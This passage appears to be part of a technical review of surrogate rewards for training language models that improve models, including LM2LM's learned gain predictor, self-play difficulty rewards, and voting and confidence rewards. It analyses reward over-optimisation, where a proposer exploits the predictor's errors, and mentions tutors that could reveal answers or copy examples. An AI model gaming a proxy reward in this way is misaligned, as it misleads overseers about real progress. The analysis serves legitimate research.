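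Several other rules adjust the reward. A proposal that the builder can't implement gets −6. One that repeats an earlier experiment ranks below every valid proposal in its group, because otherwise the model could keep resubmitting a recipe that had already worked. Unusual proposals get a small bonus. Unlike GRPO, LM2LM doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so a group of nearly equal proposals has little influence.

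Predicted gains also appear in the proposer's prompts. Each prompt includes a history of earlier experiments on the task, and because real results are scarce, Lin and colleagues fill out these histories with past proposals and their predicted gains. A mistaken prediction can therefore mislead the proposer through its prompt as well as its reward.

By step 96, the predictor had scored about 24,600 proposals for about $860, or three to four cents each, while an average real run cost about $200.

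### How the proposer learns the predictor's mistakes

Let ḡ be the real gain after the same scaling and clipping. The real objective then splits into two parts:

E[ḡ] = E[r] + E[ḡ − r]

Training raises the first part, the average predicted reward, but ignores the second, the average prediction error. An error that is the same for every proposal does no harm, because subtracting the group's average removes it. Errors that favour particular kinds of proposal are dangerous, because training makes those kinds more common.

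A NanoChat proposal shows this over-optimisation. It changed how many tokens the optimiser processes before each weight update, a change that none of the 100 initial records covered. The predictor gave it rewards of 0.7 to 1.25, but its real reward on held-out tasks was about −1.46. In a version of LM2LM that never added new records, the share of NanoChat proposals with this change rose from about 30 per cent to 79 per cent by step 64.

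Suppose all the other proposals have a predicted and real reward of 1, and the predictor gives this one 1.25. As this proposal's share rises from 30 to 79 per cent, the average predicted reward rises from 1.08 to 1.20, while the average real reward falls from 0.26 to −0.94. Someone watching only the predicted reward would think training was going well.

To test the predictor, Lin and colleagues trained the proposer for 128 steps and ran four of its proposals for each of 60 held-out prompts. They compared predicted and real advantages, because advantages determine which proposals become more probable. With fixed records, the cosine between the two fell from 0.69 at step 16 to −0.42 at step 128. The predictor ordered 72 per cent of pairs correctly at step 16 but only 37 per cent at step 128, which is worse than guessing.

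Good results on past experiments are therefore weak evidence of how a predictor will perform once a model trains against it. If gains and predictions are roughly normally distributed, Wang and colleagues' correlation of 0.90 on OLMo3 corresponds to putting about 86 per cent of pairs in the right order, but nobody had optimised those experiments to score well with the predictor.

### Running the proposals that look best

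LM2LM counters this by running some of the current proposer's highest-rated proposals and adding the measured gains to the predictor's records. It does 31, 38 and 31 of these runs after steps 16, 40 and 64, respectively. The new results go into the predictor's prompt, so its weights don't change. Including the initial records, LM2LM uses 200 real runs.

In the NanoChat case, the first recalibration ran seven proposals that included the harmful change, and five of them did worse than the reference recipe. The predictor then gave the change a reward of −1.66, close to its real value. The proposer took time to adjust, so the share of proposals with the change rose to 45 per cent at step 24 before falling to 8 per cent by step 64.

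The table compares the predictor's fidelity with and without recalibration. A proposal is wrongly reinforced if training makes it more probable even though its real gain is below its group's average.

| Measure | Fixed records, step 16 | Fixed records, step 128 | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between predicted and real advantages | 0.69 | −0.42 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| Pairs in the right order | 72% | 37% | 61% to 69% |
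| Wrongly reinforced proposals | 18% | 55% | 30% to 36% |

Chance accounts for some of the differences. At step 16, neither version had any new records, yet 18 per cent of reinforced proposals were wrong in one and at least 30 per cent in the other. The collapse by step 128 is much larger than that gap.

The two versions also write different proposals by then, so Lin and colleagues scored one set of proposals with both the initial and the updated records. At step 128, scoring with the initial records put 44 per cent of pairs in the right order, and scoring with the updated records put 61 per cent. The improvement must come from the updated records, because nothing else differed. Nearly two pairs in five are still in the wrong order, but the proposer receives thousands of rewards, so it can learn from such a noisy signal provided the errors don't consistently favour one kind of proposal.

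LM2LM runs only the proposals that the predictor rates highest, so it won't test a good idea that the predictor underrates. This kind of error goes uncorrected, and the proposer will gradually stop suggesting the idea.

WMRL, a similar method that Lin and colleagues describe as concurrent work, uses real runs to rescale the predictions at every training step. If this monotone rescaling is also increasing, it can correct the size of the predictions but not their order, which is what went wrong with fixed records.

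### Does it matter which proposals are run?

Lin and colleagues compared LM2LM with two versions that also used 200 real runs. The gains are averages on held-out autoregressive tasks (those with ordinary next-token models), in thousandths of a bit per byte:

| How the last 100 runs were chosen | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Highest-rated proposals, during training | 17.06 |
| Random records, all added at the start | 14.76 |
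| Random proposals, during training | 10.84 |

LM2LM's advantage over adding records at the start is a modest 2.3 points, about as much as its score rose between steps 96 and 128 (from 17.06 to 19.40). But LM2LM did better on 70 per cent of the held-out prompts, which makes it less likely that the advantage is due to luck alone.

Random recalibration did worst, mostly because of its results on OLMo models. Its first batch included a proposal that replaced part of OLMo's attention mechanism and happened to lower the loss on its task by 1.43 per cent. After this result was recorded, the predictor began to reward the change. By step 96 the change appeared in 53 per cent of the proposals for held-out OLMo tasks, where it made the models worse on average. Random recalibration's average gain on OLMo was −6.37, compared with 7.39 for LM2LM.

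OLMo supplies 29 of the 60 held-out prompts, so this difference alone lowers the overall average by about 6.7 points, slightly more than the whole 6.2-point gap. The result is weak evidence against random selection in general, since another random batch might not have included that proposal. It is better evidence that one accurate measurement can mislead a predictor when it doesn't carry over to other tasks.

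### Gains on new tasks

The next table compares LM2LM with other proposers on held-out tasks, using real training runs. Gains for diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one, are in hundredths of a nat per token. Harmful proposals are those that did worse than the reference recipe.

| Proposer | Autoregressive gain | Harmful | Diffusion gain | Harmful |
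|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| Same, with 300 records in its prompt | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 | 13.9% |
| Same, fine-tuned on all 300 records | −12.19 | 71.5% | −3.09 | 54.2% |
| Same, fine-tuned on the 114 successes | −22.95 | 66.5% | −3.72 | 52.8% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 | 38.9% |
| GPT-6-sol, with 300 records in its prompt | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0% |
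| LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

Fine-tuning on the successes is similar to a single round of ReST-EM, yet on autoregressive tasks it made the proposer much worse. The records were informative, since the same model improved when it had them in its prompt. The small number of examples doesn't fully explain the result either, because SEAL improved after training on only 50 self-edits per round. But SEAL's examples were the model's own writing, and each had beaten four alternatives for the same passage. By contrast, Lin and colleagues drew the proposals from a library of possible changes and counted a proposal as a success if it improved one particular model. Imitating it on a different model may do harm, as with the OLMo change. Their experiments don't test this explanation.

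LM2LM's average gain on autoregressive tasks also depends heavily on one family, Qwen3. Its average there is 67.58, and those 12 prompts account for about 79 per cent of the total gain across all 60. Without Qwen3, the average drops to 4.42, still ahead of the best alternative at 3.09. On NanoChat, the average is −1.89, so LM2LM's proposals are slightly worse than leaving the recipe alone. That is much better than −10.84 with fixed records, but GPT-6-sol with records did better on every NanoChat prompt.

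The Qwen3 result seems to reflect more than memorised recipes. When Lin and colleagues removed every Qwen3 experiment from training and from the predictor's records, LM2LM still averaged a gain of 53.72 on that family, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6-sol with records. But it beat GPT-6-sol on only 62.5 per cent of the prompts, which means much of its lead comes from large gains on some prompts.

Lin and colleagues emphasise that LM2LM's data cost 33 per cent less than the 300 records, at $40,100 against $60,000. Including the cost of reinforcement learning raises LM2LM's total to $56,100, which removes most of the saving. For autoregressive tasks, GPT-6-sol is a stronger baseline without records than with them, and it then requires no experiments.

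### From training recipes to self-edits

LM2LM's target is validation loss, not accuracy, although for three of the four autoregressive families this loss is measured on text from ten benchmarks, including maths and coding problems. The predicted gain is therefore a surrogate for loss, which is itself a surrogate for accuracy. The average gain for autoregressive models is a 1.28 per cent reduction in loss, and Lin and colleagues don't report how many more questions the improved models answer correctly.

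In LM2LM, the model that writes the proposals is also separate from the model they improve, which is much smaller and trained from scratch in each experiment. LM2LM therefore has the advantages of a separate teacher and student, and old records stay valid. In SEAL, the records would become outdated unless the predictor's input included information about how the model had changed. The predictor's prompt could include some of the model's current answers about the passage, which would at least show which facts the model already gets right.

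Replacing SEAL's inner update would also save much less money. At $3 per GPU-hour, the price Wang and colleagues use, testing one self-edit with three random seeds costs about 14 cents. A prediction in LM2LM costs three to four cents, and one from Wang and colleagues' more expensive predictor costs about 39 cents. A predictor makes sense when each update takes hours, but for a small model and a short passage, running the update can cost less than predicting its result.

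So far, the only evidence for LM2LM comes from Lin and colleagues' own experiments, which apparently used one reinforcement learning run for each version. Wang and colleagues' tests are not an independent check, because the two papers share most of their authors. Repeating LM2LM with different random seeds would show how much its results depend on which proposals it happens to run.

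## Can the difficulty of a question stand in for what is learnt from it?

LM2LM's predictor needs records of real training runs. A simpler surrogate needs no such records and uses the model's success rate over several attempts at a proposed problem. The model has little left to learn from a problem it always solves, and if it never solves a problem, it produces no correct answer to learn from. The most useful problems should therefore be those it solves only some of the time.

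Self-play systems use this idea. A proposer writes problems, and a solver trains on them with reinforcement learning. Sundaram and colleagues trace the arrangement to a 2017 system by Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues, in which an agent called Alice set tasks that were just hard enough for another agent called Bob. In the terms used so far, the problems are the self-edit and the solver's training is the inner update. The solver's success rate on the proposed problems is a surrogate for the true target, which is its improvement on problems that matter, such as those in a maths test.

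### Rare successes or an even split

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model in both roles on small Python tasks. Each task involves a program, its input and its output. The solver has to work out one of these from the others, and running the program shows whether it succeeded, so nobody has to write or label any problems. The proposer's reward is the one described earlier, where s is the share of attempts that succeed:

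r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 otherwise

Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty get the highest reward, but the formula gives it to tasks that the solver rarely gets right. With eight attempts, one success gives a reward of 0.875 and four give 0.5.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a reward that does peak at one half:

r = 1 − 2·|s − ½|

The proposer and the solver are separate copies of one base model. No program checks the solver's answers, so s is the share of them that match its most common answer. The proposer's reward is 1 when s is one half and 0 when s is 0 or 1.

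Both systems improved their solvers. Absolute Zero raised the average score of a seven-billion-weight coding model on code and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best earlier model tested, which was trained on 57,000 curated problems. The coding model's maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was about code. *R-Zero* reports gains of 6.49 points in maths and 7.54 in general reasoning for a four-billion-weight model, but smaller gains in general reasoning for an eight-billion-weight model (3.81) and a three-billion-weight one (3.65). The approach has since spread to games and agents, according to *LongZero* (2026), which applies it to reasoning over long texts.

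These results show that solvers can improve on problems that a model wrote, but not how much the difficulty reward contributed. The best evidence on that in Absolute Zero comes from a version that trains only the solver, so the proposer's problem-writing can change only as a side effect. Starting from a general model that averaged 39.8, the full system reached 46.8 and this version reached 45.4, which is 80 per cent of the improvement without any difficulty reward. The remaining 1.4 points are equivalent to five more right answers on AIME, a 30-question maths competition that counts towards the average. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training the proposer may not be the most critical factor for now.

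### Why a half-solved problem might teach the most

Suppose the solver succeeds on a problem with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of this reward is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. Variance matters because the solver learns from differences in reward between its attempts. If all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and there is no gradient. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) show in *LILO* that most existing methods provably fail to learn from questions that the model always or never answers correctly.

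With eight attempts and a reliable answer key, the figures are:

| Success rate p | Variance | Chance of no gradient | Average reward, Absolute Zero | Average reward, R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 66% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 66% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

At p = 0.05, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent, so about two groups in three are wasted. The same proportion is wasted at p = 0.95, because every attempt in those groups succeeds. At p = 0.5, fewer than one group in a hundred is wasted.

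The amount learnt can vary more between questions than the variance does. Let p = σ(x), where x is a single weight. The slope of p is p(1 − p), so one gradient step of size α raises x by α·p(1 − p) and raises p by about α·[p(1 − p)]². That is 0.0625α at p = 0.5 but 0.0023α at 0.05 or 0.95, about 28 times less. GRPO narrows the gap by dividing advantages by their standard deviation, which strengthens the signal from groups with only one success or one failure. This division can't help when all the attempts have the same result.

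Absolute Zero's reward treats p = 0.05 and p = 0.95 very differently, even though the variance is the same. One can defend this, since a solver that already succeeds 95 per cent of the time has only five points left to gain. However, the difficulty it favours depends on the number of attempts, n. The average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

which peaks at p = 0.26 with eight attempts and at p = 0.11 with 32. More attempts make it more likely that the solver succeeds at least once on a very hard problem, which the proposer then gets a high reward for.

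*Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) provides some direct evidence by estimating how useful individual steps of a solution are. The model's own steps had almost no value on problems it solved five times out of five. Replacing one of its steps with another model's helped most on problems of intermediate difficulty. On problems it failed all five times, one replacement was often not enough, because a solution might contain several mistakes. These measurements fit the variance argument, but they concern success on the same problem, not what the model can do on other problems after training.

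### What the success rate leaves out

As with the gradient scores described earlier, the benefit of a small training step depends on the lengths of the training and target gradients and the angle between them. The variance argument concerns only the length of the training gradient.

Suppose a gradient's length is proportional to p(1 − p), and the target is a geometry test. The solver gets a number puzzle right half of the time, and the cosine between the puzzle's gradient and the target's is 0.1. It gets a geometry exercise right 90 per cent of the time, with a cosine of 0.6. The puzzle contributes 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 and the exercise 0.09 × 0.6 = 0.054. The exercise helps more than twice as much, but both difficulty rewards favour the puzzle. The puzzle would earn the same reward even if its cosine were negative and training on it made the solver worse at geometry.

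A middling success rate can also come from a badly written problem. One of SOAR's teachers wrote a question in which Tom covers a 15 by 8 metre garden with a tarp at 10.50 per square metre. The student must find the lowest price Tom might pay for "more than one tarp". The teacher's answer was 1,260, the price of one tarp, but 2,520 is just as reasonable. A solver that gives each answer half of the time has a success rate of one half and the maximum variance, but it can learn only which reading the answer key uses.

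A wrong answer key can make the solver worse. Another of SOAR's questions asks for the area of a path one metre wide around the same garden. The correct answer is 50 square metres, and a solver that leaves out the four corners gets 46. If the solver leaves them out half of the time and the key gives 46, the proposer gets the same reward as it would with the correct key, but training makes the mistake more common.

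Absolute Zero avoids most wrong answer keys by running the code. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, because a program that prints a random result would otherwise look like a moderately difficult task. A program that prints heads or tails at random still passes this check half of the time. Running the code also doesn't show whether a task is relevant, since a long, pointless calculation can have a known correct answer and a success rate of one half.

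### Rewarding the measured improvement

SOAR tests the alternative directly by rewarding its teacher for the student's measured gain on hard problems. Teacher and student both start as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion weights. Sundaram and colleagues chose problems from the collections MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench that this model failed to solve in all 128 attempts. Training on these problems alone meets the obstacle in the table above, because almost every group of attempts fails. The teacher therefore has to find easier problems that lead towards the hard ones.

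The teacher never sees the hard problems. It writes sets of 64 questions with answers, and four students train separately on each set for ten steps. Each student then attempts 64 hard problems. Every question in the set receives the same reward, which is the average of the four students' gains in accuracy. The gains are averaged because one extra right answer changes a single student's accuracy by 1.6 points. The students then return to their starting weights. When the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, a student trained on the best set becomes the new starting point.

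For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained other teachers with Absolute Zero's formula in place of the measured gain. The student attempted each question 32 times, and the reward for a set was the average of 1 − s over its questions, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeeded, counting questions it never solved as zero. The comparison therefore tests a reward that favours questions solved about one time in nine, not R-Zero's reward, which is highest for questions solved half the time.

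To evaluate the teachers, Sundaram and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each and trained new students on them together with the hard training problems. The table gives the percentage of held-out hard problems that these students solved at least once in 32 attempts, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 | 6.9 ± 2.7 |
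| With questions from difficulty teachers | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 | 9.1 ± 5.2 |
| With questions from measured-gain teachers | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 | 9.0 ± 4.0 or 11.1 ± 2.9 |
| With 128 questions from MATH's training set | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 14.6 ± 1.4 |

No teacher trained on OlympiadBench, so the two measured-gain results there are for teachers trained on MATH and HARP, respectively.

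Difficulty is a useful surrogate here, since questions from the difficulty teachers helped on all three collections. Questions from the measured-gain teachers did better on MATH and HARP, but this advantage is less certain than it appears from the averages, because each collection had only three difficulty teachers and four measured-gain teachers, and students of the same teacher are not independent. If one counts teachers instead of students, the standard error of the five-point difference on MATH is also close to five points. On OlympiadBench, the measured-gain teacher trained on MATH did no better than the difficulty teachers. Ordinary questions written by people did best on all three collections, although nobody had chosen them for their difficulty or measured their effect.

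### Stability and variety

One of the three difficulty teachers failed: its students made little or no progress on any of the three collections. The others did much better, and some produced highly effective questions. Students of different measured-gain teachers had similar results. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Sundaram and colleagues write that rewards based on student progress avoid instability "reliably". That is a strong claim to base on so few teachers. The three difficulty teachers and the four measured-gain teachers trained on MATH make seven, and if exactly one of them failed at random, it would be a difficulty teacher 43 per cent of the time.

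The evidence on variety is more convincing. Sundaram and colleagues measured it with the Vendi Score, which estimates the number of distinct concepts in a set of questions. For 128 questions, the untrained teacher scored 34.9. Teachers trained on measured gains scored 32.0 on MATH and 34.7 on HARP, but those trained on difficulty scored only 10.8. During training, the difficulty reward rose smoothly while the variety of the questions fell.

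The reward formula makes this collapse likely because it scores each question separately. If a student solves a question one time in ten, 64 copies of it earn an average reward of 0.9. Training on 64 copies teaches the student little more than training on a few, so a reward based on measured gains would barely increase with the extra copies.

Absolute Zero partly addresses the lack of variety by showing the proposer some of its past tasks and asking for something different. When Zhao and colleagues removed these examples, the average score fell from 46.8 to 43.8, more than twice the loss from not training the proposer. SOAR's teachers instead receive the same prompt every time, so the fall from 34.9 to 10.8 may exaggerate what would happen in Absolute Zero. *Dr. Zero* (2026), a later paper that trains search agents without human-written questions, attributes the poor results of earlier methods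 on open-domain questions partly to a lack of diverse data.

### Wrong answers that still help

Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the questions. These are the percentages for each kind of teacher:

| | Untrained | Difficulty | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question is well posed | 53.6 | 63.5 | 70.0 |
| Answer is correct | 23.2 | 55.5 | 36.5 |
| Question is ambiguous | 42.4 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
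| Answer has an arithmetic error | 23.7 | 5.7 | 29.0 |

The difficulty reward produced the most correct answers. This makes sense because the student will rarely arrive at the same wrong number as the teacher, and a question earns no reward if the student never matches the teacher's answer. Errors like the one in the forgotten corners example are therefore possible but probably uncommon here. Ambiguous questions were harder to remove, which would be expected if some of the student's attempts follow one reading and some follow another.

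But correctness did not predict what the students learnt. The measured-gain teachers were more useful, although nearly two-thirds of their answers were wrong or belonged to badly posed questions. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that a model that is stuck benefits more from varied, coherent questions than from correct answers. Ambiguity can't fully explain the difference either. The question sets that led to a new starting student during SOAR's training worked about as well as the measured-gain teachers' later questions, yet 31.3 per cent of their questions were ambiguous, almost the same share as for the difficulty teachers.

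### Measuring the gain is not enough by itself

Each SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. The difficulty reward needs less compute. Scoring a set of 64 questions by difficulty takes 2,048 attempts by the student, while measuring the gain takes about 10,000 attempts across the four training runs, plus the weight updates.

Rewarding a teacher for measured gains takes more computation, but it doesn't guarantee a better teacher. Sundaram and colleagues also used this reward with teachers that wrote the question in one step and its answer in another. The reward soon stopped rising, and the students then solved between 8.0 and 11.4 per cent of the hard MATH problems in 32 attempts. All of these results are below the 14.1 per cent for the difficulty teachers, and some are below the 9.6 per cent for training on the hard problems alone. The main comparison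 may also favour the measured gain, because they chose the training settings by student performance in preliminary experiments and then used the same settings for the difficulty teachers.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about AI tutors. It calls a learning-gain reward the right objective but insufficient on its own, because the measure of learning determines whether the tutor learns to teach or to give the answer. A tutor that reveals the answer to a test question can raise the student's score without teaching anything. SOAR's teacher has less opportunity to do this because it never sees the hard problems. In early trials, teachers that saw example questions often just copied them.

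The tutors in *The Assistance Dilemma* also train with one frozen language model as the student, so they may learn to correct that model's particular mistakes. SOAR updates its student occasionally, but every student in its experiments is a version of the same three-billion-parameter model. Its teachers may therefore have learnt which questions help that model, and another student could need different ones.

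## What replaces accuracy when there are no correct answers to check?

SOAR and SEAL both need questions with known answers. Reward-free training instead uses agreement among the model's answers, the model's confidence, or the grades the model gives its own work.

### Agreement, confidence and self-grading

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use agreement. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. It samples 64 outputs for each question, and the most common answer becomes the label. Each output y then gets the reward

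r(y) = 1 if the answer in y matches the label, and 0 otherwise

and GRPO trains the model on 32 of the outputs.

Confidence rewards use the model's probabilities. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, set out the main formulas. Let pₜ(v) be the probability that the model gives to token v at position t, V the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and T the length of the output. Intuitor, a method by Xuandong Zhao and colleagues, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model is from treating all tokens as equally likely:

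r(y) = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/V) Σᵥ log[ V · pₜ(v) ]

Entropy minimisation rewards low average entropy:

r(y) = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log pₜ(v)

With two tokens to choose from, changing their probabilities from 50:50 to 90:10 raises self-certainty from 0 to 0.51 and the entropy reward from −0.69 to −0.33.

In self-grading, the reward is

r(y) = g(x, y; θ)

where g is the grade that the model with weights θ gives to its own output y for the prompt x. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. The model grades several of its own responses and then trains to prefer the better ones.

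Any of these signals could replace the answer key in SEAL's outer loop, but rewarding agreement or confidence is risky. A self-edit that repeats "The canal opened in 1859" a dozen times would probably earn a high reward even if the date were wrong, because the updated model would give the same answer each time with high confidence.

### Which signals have a derivative?

All three signals depend on the current weights. A vote is a count and a written grade is text, so neither has a useful derivative for a given set of outputs. Training treats them as constants and uses the score-function gradient.

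Entropy and self-certainty are smooth in the weights, so one can differentiate them directly on a fixed text, like an ordinary loss. One can also use them as rewards, treating them as constants when taking the gradient. The two approaches follow different terms of the same gradient. Differentiating the entropy of a fixed text follows the path term, which makes the model more confident at each position in that text. Using entropy as a reward follows the score term, which makes the model more likely to write texts in which it is already confident.

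For one confidence reward, the stop-gradient removes nothing on average. If the reward is log p(y; θ), the log-probability of the whole output, then

∇E[ log p ] = E[ log p · ∇log p ] + E[ ∇log p ]

The second average is the path term, and it is zero because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1.

Self-grading can also use a smooth score, the probability that the model assigns to the word "correct" when it grades a solution. Differentiating this score directly would be a mistake, because training could raise it by making the model label every solution correct.

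### A vote of nine

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's samples are independent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the binomial formula for how often the majority is right. For nine samples it is

P = Σ C(9, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9

where p is the probability that a single answer is right and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of nine. If single answers are right 60 per cent of the time, the vote is right 73 per cent of the time. If they are right 40 per cent of the time, the vote is right only 27 per cent of the time.

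Training on the vote widens the gap between these two cases. He and colleagues show that if the model trains until it reaches the best trade-off between matching the label and staying close to its current weights, the odds of the voted answer rise by a constant factor. That factor depends on the strength of the penalty for moving away from those weights. Suppose it is 1.5 and the model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A correct vote raises the odds to 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent, and a wrong vote lowers them to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. The table shows the average result, and what happens if the model takes a new vote each round until it always gives the same answer.

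| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer right at the start | 60% | 40% |
| Vote of nine right | 73% | 27% |
| Single answer right after one round, on average | 64% | 36% |
| Chance that the model ends up always right | 85% | 15% |

Average accuracy over the two questions stays at 50 per cent however long training lasts. In this simplified setting, voting raises accuracy on a test only if the model's most common answer is initially right on more questions than it is wrong.

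Voting finds the right answer more easily on open-ended questions, because that answer can win with less than half of the votes. If the model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10 per cent of the time, the right answer will win almost any large vote.

### Sharpening what the model already favours

Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that self-improvement works largely through what they call sharpening, in which training on the model's own judgement concentrates probability on outputs the model already favours. The model would become more likely to give its best answer at the first attempt, but it wouldn't gain new knowledge.

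He and colleagues prove a version of this for voting. They assume that every round's vote picks the same answer and that training always makes that answer more probable, and they conclude that its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition. With nine samples and a 60:40 split, the vote often changes from round to round, so the first assumption needs many more samples to hold. The second assumption must also require each update to be large enough, because a probability that rises in every round could still level off below 1.

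Their experimental results fit the theory fairly well. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already gave.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove guarantees for a simplified form of self-rewarding, in which the grade is the log-probability that the current model gives to a response. Each round holds these grades fixed and trains a new model on them, with a penalty for moving away from the current one. If a round reaches its optimum, the new probability of each response is proportional to

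p(y)^(1 + b)

where b is larger when the penalty is weaker. With b = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If there are two responses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first rises to 0.69 after one round and 0.96 after three.

In practice each round has only n samples to learn from, and this is harder when the model's probability is spread over many responses. Fu and colleagues measure the spread by κ, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, κ is about 38,000. They prove that for some problems, the failure rate after a single round is at least about

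√(κ · log|Π| / n)

where |Π| is the number of candidate models. Over repeated rounds, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the influence of the starting κ falls exponentially with the number of rounds. This is their explanation of how a model that starts out uncertain can still improve.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The best model for the penalised objective must be among the candidates. In every round, the most likely response to every prompt must keep some minimum probability, and it must stay ahead of the second most likely response by some minimum margin. The last two assumptions already include part of the stability one would like to prove.

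The single-round bound counts a model as failing only if it assigns its own top-ranked response a probability of at most one half. A model that assigns 95 per cent probability to the wrong answer, such as 1859 for the year the canal opened, therefore counts as a success. The guarantees help explain why self-rewarding makes a model consistent, but they don't connect consistency with accuracy without an extra assumption.

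Even a model that is usually right can get worse if training sharpens whole responses. Suppose the model can reach the right answer through 60 different solutions, each with probability 0.01, and a wrong answer through eight solutions, each with probability 0.05. It is right 60 per cent of the time. If training squares each solution's probability and rescales the results to sum to one, the model is right only 23 per cent of the time, because each wrong solution was more probable than each right one. A majority vote would favour the right answer here, since it counts answers regardless of how the model reached them.

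### How much do models improve?

Zuo and colleagues trained models separately on each of four tests. AMC, like AIME, is a maths competition, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. These are the percentages of answers that were right before and after TTRL:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
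| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains in maths are large. On MATH-500, the accuracy curve for Qwen2.5-Math-7B came close to that of the same model trained on the correct answers.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 problems, a lower share than at each of the next three levels. Its outputs on these problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After TTRL they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2 per cent. The original model may often have produced long outputs without a usable answer. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues also attributes early gains to learning the output format.

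However, sharpening the model's answers to each question separately can't explain all of the improvement. Before training, a majority vote over 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4 per cent of MATH-500. If TTRL had only made the model settle on its original majority answers, its accuracy could not have exceeded that figure. After training, the average accuracy of single answers was above 66.4 per cent, and the accuracy of the vote had risen to 85.2 per cent.

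Zuo and colleagues suggest that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. An output that differs from the wrong label gets a reward of 0, which is usually correct because the output is usually wrong too. They call this a "lucky hit". On AIME, only 37 per cent of the first labels were right, but 92 per cent of the rewards were.

But accurate rewards don't necessarily push the model in the right direction. Suppose eight samples date the canal to 1859 three times, to 1869 (the correct date) once, and to four other years once each. The vote picks 1859. The four other wrong dates correctly get 0, so half of the rewards are right. The average reward is 0.375, which gives 1859 an advantage of +0.625 and every other date, including 1869, an advantage of −0.375. The update therefore makes the wrong answer more probable. The 92 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because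 if a model is right 13 per cent of the time, giving every output 0 would make 87 per cent of the rewards accurate.

### Why wrong labels may cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step combines the gradients of many questions into one change to the weights. At normal batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question, so a wrong label does little harm by itself. The harm depends on whether the wrong labels in a batch push the weights in the same direction.

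For example, suppose each of 100 questions contributes 1 unit to a shared direction that improves the model, and 25 of them have wrong labels that each add an error of 4 units at right angles to that direction. If the errors are unrelated, they add up like a random walk to about 4 × √25 = 20 units, and the cosine between the update and the shared direction is 0.98. If the errors all point the same way, they add up to 100 units and the cosine is 0.71. A larger batch makes unrelated errors smaller relative to the shared direction, but it doesn't do this for errors that all point the same way.

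Wilson and colleagues measured the gradients of five Qwen and Llama models with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights. After correcting for the noise from sampling questions, the cosine between the voting gradient and the gradient from correct answers was between 1.00 and 1.01, so the two were indistinguishable. They then corrupted the correct rewards of one Qwen model in different ways:

| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Corrected cosine |
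|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct answers, with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct answers, with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct answers, with more errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

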